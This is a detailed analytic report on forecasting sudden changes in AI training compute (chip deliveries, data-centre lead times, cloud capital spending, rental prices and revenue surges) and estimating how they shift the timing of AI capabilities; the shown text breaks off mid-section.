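# Forecasting sudden shifts in AI training compute and their effect on when AI capabilities arrive

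## Training compute, who buys it, and the kinds of sudden shift

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to AI. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability often extrapolate this growth. But the growth depends on the revenue and borrowing of a handful of companies, a long chain of factories and building sites, and choices about how to use working chips. Any of these can change abruptly. This report is about forecasting such changes and estimating by how many months or years they shift the arrival of a capability. Both tasks require a common set of units.

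The basic unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Compute for a training run is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The two are easy to mix up because writers often abbreviate both the same way.

### One training run in numbers

The size of a run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that peak which the chips actually reach (the utilisation), times the length of the run in seconds. Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that leading developers widely used in 2024, and run them for 90 days. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, rounds the H100's peak speed to 10^15 FLOP per second and assumes 40% utilisation. With those values:

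$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.40 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The same run takes 216 million chip-hours. At $2 per hour, roughly the going rental price in 2024, that comes to about $430 million.

Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and they sit idle when something breaks. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. They assume even less for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. At 25% utilisation, the total in the example falls to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP with the same number of chips.

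The example is realistic in scale. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's xAI, reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The largest run in Epoch AI's public summary, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the cluster in the example about 145 days. Larger runs may well exist, since developers have published little about the compute behind their recent models.

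### What developers do with their compute

A run like this occupies only part of a developer's chips. From here on, training compute means the operations used to train a model that people will use. Experiment compute goes into trial runs meant to find better methods. Inference compute runs the finished models for customers or the developer's own staff. Training and experiment compute together make up R&D compute.

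Outsiders can rarely see how a company divides its chips between these uses. The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's, for OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, the company's compute costs were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which makes research cost $2 billion for the year. It then combined research and training into $5 billion of R&D compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between them. It priced the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, at roughly $500 million. The remaining $4.5 billion or so, two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending that year,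 went to experiments and related work, such as generating synthetic training data and training models that were never released.

This is uncertain, partly because the investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections. The figures also measure spending rather than operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, with more waiting, debugging and failed jobs, so the experiments' share of FLOP is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

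The pattern does not seem unique to OpenAI. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Three companies are a small sample, and each estimate has wide error bars, but in all three cases final runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending.

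The balance between R&D and inference changes more. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, according to calculations from its IPO prospectus in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Much of the remainder is R&D, but it also includes Anthropic's internal use of its Claude models, which is inference by the definition above.

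### Owners, renters and the installed stock

The companies that train the best-known models mostly do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from these and other cloud providers. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own very large numbers of chips, but the labs share those chips with cloud customers and with the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

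OpenAI rents compute as a deliberate policy. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), describes "partnering rather than owning" as a way to keep the balance sheet light and commit capital in instalments as demand appears, even though securing compute requires commitments years in advance. Because compute can be rented, the location of data centres is a poor guide to who has it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also cautions. For instance, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese developers will have access in 2026 to roughly a million H100s' worth of capacity through foreign clouds, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

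OpenAI is also the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. Friar put it at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Power is convenient for comparing data centres, but it understates the growth in compute because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Analysts therefore convert it to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Over those two years, power grew a little over ninefold and compute about seventeenfold. The 2025 compute estimate has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, because Epoch AI has to guess which chips draw the power.

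The world's total is even less certain, because sellers report chips when they sell them, which is before the chips are in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, about 16 million of those were working at that date, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. The working chips are the installed stock, and 16 million is the reference figure here.

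Epoch AI's median estimates for the leading developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of that stock (about half, if the longer delay is right). The estimates are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. The rest of the stock serves recommendation systems, smaller developers, open models, and work in fields like biology and robotics. A single developer's compute can therefore grow for a while much faster than the world's, if the developer rents chips that would otherwise have gone to somebody else.

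H100-equivalents compare chips by peak speed, which suits training reasonably well but inference less well, because running a model for many users also depends heavily on memory. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Forecasters who estimate inference capacity from peak speed will therefore miss a good part of that growth.

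### Comparing compute across years

A FLOP in 2026 also yields more capability than a FLOP in 2023 did, because researchers have found better ways to train. Software efficiency is the amount of capability that one unit of compute produces with current methods, and its growth is called algorithmic progress. People usually measure this progress by how much less compute a developer now needs for the same result. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites an older estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved roughly every nine months. The same article warns that progress on one narrow test probably overstates progress in general, since some of the tricks only work on that test.

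Effective compute is the number of physical operations multiplied by software efficiency relative to a base year. If methods have become twice as efficient since the base year, the run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP above counts as 6 × 10^26 of effective compute. This makes models from different years comparable. A chip shortage might also do less damage than it first appears to, because better methods could make up for the missing chips. It is hard to know whether they would, because finding better methods may itself take compute. Some ideas only work at large scale, and others are found only after many trial runs.

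To measure what a model can do, many forecasts use the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR popularised. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model may take much more or much less than an hour to do them.

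### Four ways for compute to change

News about AI infrastructure tends to run together four kinds of event that have quite different consequences for training.

A demand shock is an abrupt change in how much compute buyers want at a given price. Anthropic's growth in early 2026 caused one. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter, and the company sought more chips. In April it signed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added the cloud provider CoreWeave. It also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and late May, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. New capacity takes many months to build, so a jump in demand first raises prices and creates a queue.

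A supply shock is an abrupt change in how much compute sellers can deliver at a given price. Export rules are a clear example, since they can change overnight while demand stays the same. ServerNews reports that in January 2026 the United States began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to Chinese customers, subject to security conditions. Any licences that officials grant would be a favourable supply shock for Chinese developers. Price and quantity together help to distinguish supply shocks from demand shocks. A jump in demand tends to raise both the price and the quantity sold, while a drop in supply raises the price and reduces the quantity.

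Growth can also shift to a new rate and stay there. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, new AI computing capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold during 2023. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some of the data suggest that growth has slowed further, but Epoch AI cannot distinguish this from noise or from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

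That difficulty is general. If a developer's compute triples every year and a one-time event, such as an accident, destroys a third of it, the developer will stay a little over four months behind its old path once growth resumes at the old rate. If nothing is lost but growth slows from threefold to twofold a year, the developer will also be a third short after twelve months, and an observer who looks only at that month's total cannot tell the two cases apart. After three years, the shortfall from slower growth is 70%.

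Finally, a developer can move existing compute from one use to another. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, probably took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had focused on a later stage of training, where it did not yet know how to use very large amounts of compute productively, and market pressure probably discouraged it from waiting to find out. A forecaster who tracked only final runs might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was short of chips or money.

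A developer may be unable to move some of the chips that run its models to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may lack operational control over those chips.

One event can fit several of these categories. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in response to a demand shock, and the rental reallocated compute from one developer to another without adding to the world's installed stock.

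### From headlines to training runs

The distinction matters most when the news is about orders. After Anthropic made its prospectus public in October 2026, Forlini (2026) ran the headline *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, while Tom's Hardware added up the contracts named in the filing and got roughly $800 billion. The second total mixes minimum payments, ceilings and the outlet's own estimates, and the contracts behind it run as late as 2036. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports about $321.4 billion in leases that Anthropic had signed by the end of June but that had not yet started. Anthropic's entire compute bill for the six months to the end of June was under $9 billion.

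Several things have to happen before an order of this kind makes any training run larger. Someone has to deliver the capacity, and Anthropic says it buys 12 to 18 months ahead. The contract also has to stay in force, and the deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, allows either side to leave on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. Then the company has to assign the chips to R&D even though paying customers want them too, and use them for a bigger final run rather than more experiments. OpenAI's announcements call for the same caution. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, says OpenAI had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW of American capacity by 2029, but four months earlier the company had about 1.9 GW in use.

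Training runs can also grow without new chip orders. The run of 100,000 H100s worked out above would have used less than 6% of OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet for three months. If enough of its chips were close together, OpenAI could have doubled or tripled a run of that size without ordering any more, and news about orders would not have revealed the increase.

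## How orders become working compute, and why growth may slow by itself

A chip on order does no work, so the installed stock at the end of a year is the stock at the start plus whatever operators switched on in between, minus whatever they retired. Retirements are still small, because the stock has grown so fast that most of it is new. Leaving them out gives

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + D_t$$

where *S* is the installed stock and *D* is the year's deliveries of working chips.

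The reference figure for the compute stock at the end of 2025 is 16 million H100-equivalents. To triple that in a year, operators would have to add 32 million, twice as much as they had running at the start. If only half of that arrived, the stock would still double. Even if orders collapsed and deliveries stopped completely, the stock would stay at 16 million and every developer would keep the compute it already had.

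Tripling again the year after would take another 96 million. The stock's growth rate falls unless deliveries grow as fast as the stock. The table below shows the stock at the end of each year, in millions of H100-equivalents, under five assumptions.

| Deliveries from 2026 on | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple every year | 16 | 48 | 144 | 432 |
| Half the level of the row above | 16 | 32 | 80 | 224 |
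| Grow 2.5-fold every year | 16 | 43 | 109 | 276 |
| Whatever 2025's spending buys | 16 | 30 | 48 | 71 |
| Stop | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The calculation starts from deliveries of about 10.7 million in 2025, derived from Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled that year. The row with constant spending also uses Epoch AI's figure that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. With annual spending held at its 2025 level, the stock in that row grows by 87% in the first year and 49% in the third.

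The 2.5-fold row is closest to the recent trend in chip sales, and it shows how growth can slow without any shock. According to a January 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. That figure is for total capacity and the 2.5-fold trend is for new capacity, so both can be right. But if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total must slow towards that rate too.

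But Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's count.

### Why bigger orders may take longer

Edelman and Ho gave a reason to expect slower growth in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They think investors are more likely to pay for something like a tenfold expansion of compute, see what it earns, and then decide on the next than to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Somebody convinced that more compute always yields better AI could in theory fund the larger expansion immediately, and in GATE, an economic model of AI investment, the optimal choice is to invest $25 trillion right away. Edelman and Ho call that prediction dubious because the returns are too uncertain and the sums too large. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure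 in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

To see what it earns they must wait until the compute is running and a model trained on it is in customers' hands. The length of that wait depends on the lead time, and larger purchases run into slower processes. A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days. A data centre takes a year or more, and once orders exceed what existing chip factories (fabs) can produce, somebody has to build a new one. Edelman and Ho estimate:

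| What the purchase requires | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

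The lead time rises from zero to four or five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a range of four tenfold steps. Their rule of thumb is therefore that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year.

They apply the rule to OpenAI, which by their figures had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth simply continued, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but with the longer lead times it would take until around 2035. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a typical data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so a trillion dollars would buy about 23 GW, or twelve times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

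The five-year delay is longer than the rule of thumb alone implies. A trillion dollars is 1.8 tenfold steps above $15 billion, so if OpenAI kept placing larger orders without waiting to see how the previous ones paid off, the last would arrive 1.8 years late, in about 2032. Edelman and Ho get to 2035 by adding up the delays from each step, which would fit a scenario where each round of investment waits for the results of the one before. Much of the predicted slowdown therefore depends on investors waiting for those results, rather than on how long data centers and their power supply take to build.

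The essay is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. The main text says lead times rise by a year per tenfold increase, but the closing passage says they might rise by "4 months instead of 8 months", as if eight were the central estimate. With eight months, and no waiting between orders, the trillion-dollar stock would arrive 1.2 years late rather than 1.8.

Edelman and Ho also give the best-known counterexample, xAI's Colossus, whose first phase was built in 122 days when a project of that size would normally have taken one to two years. They add that companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and that a government in enough of a hurry could pay to shorten the schedule. They still expect lead times to lengthen, though perhaps by less than they estimate.

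Later evidence on how long data centres take to build is mixed. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and take around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Two years is the bottom of the range in the table, and no longer than Edelman and Ho allow for a data centre costing a tenth as much. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the gigawatt-scale sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. The essay expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030. Its first phase now looks likely to open in January 2028, though that would not complete the campus.

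Growth in the size of the largest AI data centers seems to have paused. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, but nothing much bigger than xAI's Colossus 2 will open before the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects growth to return to trend around the start of 2028, when Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids come online. This looks more like a gap between two waves of construction than a permanent slowdown.

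The argument is limited in two ways when applied to training. First, it concerns a developer's whole stock of compute, and training can grow faster than the stock if it gets a larger share. Edelman and Ho thought in 2025 that such a shift could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another one or two years. By that estimate, the period is almost over. Second, the argument assumes that a developer must build new data centers for each expansion. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, so they can take over capacity that someone else decided to build years earlier. A developer with enough money can therefore have short lead times even when the industry's are long.

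### How long the leading developers can outgrow the industry

Renting other people's chips only works while other people have them. Josh You of Epoch AI worked out in May 2026 how long that might last. He put OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world's stock triples. Their share after *t* years is then

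$$0.20 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that there is hardly anyone left to take chips from, and the two companies can grow only about as fast as the industry does.

Quadrupling every year from then on would require the whole industry's deliveries to quadruple too. Josh You says capital spending would have to more than double each year, even after allowing for better chips. With his figure of 30% better value annually, spending would have to roughly triple each year. If AI capital spending is $1 trillion in 2027, as he supposes, it would have to pass $9 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of today's world output. He thinks growth on that scale is feasible only if AI has started speeding up the economy dramatically.

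He presents the calculation as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on its inputs. He notes that the headroom runs out sooner if four or five developers share the growth. The five leading developers together had about 38% of the stock, so at the same relative growth they would pass 80% in a little over two and a half years. The industry's growth rate matters just as much. If the world's stock follows the 2.5-fold row in the first table, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach 80% in a little over three years, early in 2029. Slower industry growth brings them to the limit sooner and also limits them to slower growth after that.

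OpenAI and Anthropic might also slow well before 80%, because cloud customers hold much of the remaining compute under long contracts, and Google and Meta need many chips for advertising and recommendations. To get more compute, OpenAI and Anthropic have to outbid them. Anthropic did this for Colossus 1, possibly at a steep premium. The rental costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

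Reaching the limit may slow the leaders only modestly. If the industry is still tripling its stock, they go from quadrupling to tripling theirs, and You sees no reason to expect AI progress to stall in 2029. The slowdown would be much sharper if industry growth had dropped to about 1.5-fold by then, as it does by the third year of the constant-spending row.

### What spending and deliveries showed in 2026

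OpenAI's spending has so far not slowed as the lead-time argument might suggest. Its compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year when Edelman and Ho wrote. Its president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites have OpenAI and Anthropic each reaching 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, which would roughly quadruple their compute again once newer chips are counted. But one year of fast growth cannot refute an argument about the 2030s. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 already implies slower growth. It puts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and 12 GW at the end of that year would mean 2.5-fold annual growth in power, down from threefold.

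The industry also does not appear to be waiting for returns before it commits more. OpenAI gave investors a compute budget of around $600 billion in February 2026, and by July it was showing them $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). At the end of September, Alphabet, Google's parent, had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Companies can see their revenue every week, and investors may need no other signal. The way these companies reveal their plans still shows some caution about steps, since they give spending guidance for one year at a time and revise it every quarter.

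Capital spending by the big cloud companies is the most useful public indicator for the whole industry, since those companies own most of the world's AI chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025. After the four companies released their first-quarter results in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the plans totaled at least $640 billion in January, $720 billion to $745 billion in July, and $720 billion to $740 billion at the end of October. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

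The October total includes about $220 billion from Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion from Alphabet, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion from Meta. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same figures. The four companies had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so they would need to spend roughly $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter to reach that total.

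Microsoft had told investors to expect more than $50 billion of spending in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, according to Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*. It then lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* explains that outside suppliers of AI computing capacity were delivering late. Demand still looked strong, with sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, up 48%.

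Satellite images from 21 October showed no backup generators or cooling equipment at Horizon 4, a delayed Texas data centre that the cloud provider IREN is building for Microsoft, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that IREN later moved a revenue target of more than $4 billion a year into 2027. More broadly, ServerNews, citing Business Insider, says that 30% to 50% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 might slip into 2027 or later, partly for lack of power.

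Suppose deliveries of 32 million H100-equivalents were due in 2026 and 30% of them came late. The stock would end the year at 38 million instead of 48 million, about two and a half months behind a path of annual tripling. If 50% came late, it would be about four and a half months behind. These are probably upper estimates, because operators can put some of the chips meant for delayed data centres in other buildings. The industry would catch up if the delayed sites opened in 2027 on top of that year's normal deliveries, but not if they only pushed the next sites back.

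All of this concerns compute that companies had already decided to buy. For 2027, all four have told investors to expect more spending, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. That would be 37% more than the midpoint of the 2026 range, about half of 2026's growth rate. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast from TrendForce, a market research firm that covers nine large cloud companies, including Oracle and four in China. TrendForce expects their spending to grow 60% in 2027, after 106% in 2026. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 50%.

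These percentages convert only roughly into chips. If spending grows 60% and chips are 30% better value, deliveries would roughly double in 2027, somewhat below the 2.5-fold trend. But the same method would have predicted a 2.2-fold rise for 2025, when spending grew about 70%, and Epoch AI estimates that deliveries actually rose 2.7-fold. If the method is too low by the same proportion for 2027, TrendForce's forecast implies growth on trend. Higher memory prices push the error in the other direction, because spending that covers a price rise adds no compute. Gartner, another research firm, expects spending on AI servers to rise 81% in 2027, but partly because memory costs more, according to Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*.

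The companies' cash shows the strain more clearly. In the year to September 2026, the four had $62 billion left after operating costs and capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% after it reported this, and Meta's fell about 7%.

The credit rating agency Moody's counted $644 billion in cash flow after dividends at the five largest American cloud companies and CoreWeave for the twelve months to June, but it expects them to spend over $800 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) quotes Moody's analysts warning that financing costs could eventually restrain spending, especially at companies with less room to borrow. The analysts did not forecast a fall in demand in 2027.

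OpenAI depends on outside money even more. It was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to figures from The Information in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Those figures assume revenue triples to $105 billion. A developer in this position can grow faster than the industry for as long as investors keep funding it. OpenAI's financing could tighten well before the limit described in the headroom argument, which is a few years off.

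### Ord's expectation of slowing from 2027

Even if compute kept growing on trend, each addition might improve AI capabilities less than the one before. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in a series of essays on AI scaling. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he wrote that he expected perhaps a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Part of Ord's reasoning concerns reinforcement learning, which developers had recently expanded from a small base. He thought they could increase it about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict text. He thought perhaps another tenfold increase was possible after that, since GPT-4.5 had shown that developers could afford much larger runs. Up to that point, a developer can scale reinforcement learning quickly by reassigning compute. After that,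 it needs more total compute, and deliveries and money limit how much it can get.

The other part concerns the returns to compute in general. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Ord said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. As a formula, the error is proportional to

$$C^{-0.05}$$

where *C* is training compute, so a tenfold increase removes only about 11% of the error that is left. Developers have kept up progress by supplying the tenfold increases quickly. If they come more slowly, on Ord's view, little else in this relationship makes up for it. He also suspects that benchmarks flatter recent models, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

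The LessWrong essay *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that effective compute, which is what matters, would keep growing even if investment levelled off as a share of GDP. It assumes that better algorithms triple effective compute each year and that better hardware multiplies it by another 1.4. Together, these give 4.2-fold annual growth, or a tenfold increase about every 1.6 years.

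The reply shows that a levelling-off in investment would not mean stagnation, but growth could still slow as Ord expects. OpenAI's physical compute has been growing fourfold a year. Combined with the same threefold annual algorithmic progress, this means effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or tenfold every eleven months. Under the essay's assumptions, each tenfold increase would take nineteen months. The reply also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate even if compute grew more slowly, which is the most disputed assumption in the subject.

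The events of 2026 are weak evidence about who is right, because Ord expected most of the slowing to come later. *Slowdown After 2028*, a more pessimistic essay, predicts that growth will slow between 2027 and 2029 unless AI has achieved a transformative commercial success by then. It estimates that training compute would then grow three to four times more slowly than before. Progress comparable to that of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release could take another 20 to 25 years.

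## What makes developers suddenly want more or less compute

Ord expects a slowdown that would build up over years, but demand for compute can also change within a quarter. This can happen when customers arrive faster than a developer planned, a new product or training method changes what compute is useful for, AI suddenly looks cheaper to build, or lenders lose confidence. (OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training for safety reasons in 2026, but those pauses concerned chips they already had.) These causes work at different speeds, and some move total compute and training compute in opposite directions.

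### Revenue that outruns the plan

Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave that figure at a developer conference in May, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he called the surge "too hard to handle" and said it was why the company had "difficulties with compute". Customers had been complaining about usage limits for weeks. By Anthropic's count, the number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year had doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months.

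Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in a year, which is about 1.8-fold in a quarter. Starting from $9 billion at the end of 2025, annualised revenue would have reached about $16 billion by the end of March and $30 billion in early July. It passed $30 billion around the start of April, only about three months ahead of plan. But Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so capacity ordered from a new building site in April could not serve that month's customers.

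Anthropic therefore needed chips that somebody else had already installed. It said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that Colossus 1 would give it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Its other new deals were larger but slower. Amazon agreed to supply up to 5 GW, including nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026, and the 5 GW from Google and the chip designer Broadcom won't start to arrive until 2027.

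Getting compute quickly was expensive. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the whole sum paid for Colossus 1's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. That is an upper limit, because the payments also cover part of Colossus 2. The going rate for an H100 on a one-year contract was $2.35 an hour in March, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

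That rate had risen almost 40% from a low of $1.70 in October 2025. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, SemiAnalysis found, and AI developers were renewing their leases on old chips, which kept those chips off the market. During such shortages, cloud providers that expect prices to keep rising buy hardware early, which pushes prices up further. Some of those orders would presumably disappear if providers stopped fearing a shortage.

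Anthropic's growth explains only part of the rise in rents. Rents had started climbing in late 2025, as customers adopted open models. Then memory prices jumped, server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. So a supply shock and a demand shock hit the rental market within the same few months.

Price indices differ on when rents rose. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports figures from the price tracker Ornn Data showing that rents for the H100 and the newer B200 fell during the first quarter to about 23% below their January level, and that the H100's rent did not rise sharply until May. SemiAnalysis, however, saw the market tighten sharply in the first quarter. It surveys buyers and sellers about one-year contracts and argues that posted short-term prices lag behind the prices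 in those contracts. That lag could explain the difference if Ornn relies on short-term prices.

The sources also disagree, though by less, about how much rents have risen since January. The Russian article gives 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200 by late October, whereas Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, also citing Ornn, gives 35% and 160%. Rents clearly rose a lot, but a forecaster who needs to date or measure the shock should look at more than one index.

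A revenue surge may not help training at first. Anthropic said the Colossus 1 capacity would go directly to improving service for subscribers, and it doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, the day it announced the deal. Still, it spent most of its compute budget on work other than serving customers, even though demand consistently exceeded the available compute, according to the prospectus.

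The larger effect on training comes later, through revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic brought in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025. Revenue on that scale pays for bigger compute orders, which can enlarge training runs a year or two later, when the capacity arrives.

### New products and new ways to train

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off a surge across the industry. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 and then settled to growth of about 70% a year. If they had also grown 70% in 2023, they would have ended the year less than half as large. Closing that gap would take about 19 months at 70% annual growth, so ChatGPT brought Nvidia's sales forward by at least that much.

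Extrapolating 2023's fourfold growth for two more years would have given a 16-fold increase in sales, but sales grew 70% a year and rose only about 2.9-fold. The 70% rate may not last either. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nvidia's most recent quarterly revenue, $115.8 billion, was more than double the figure of a year earlier.

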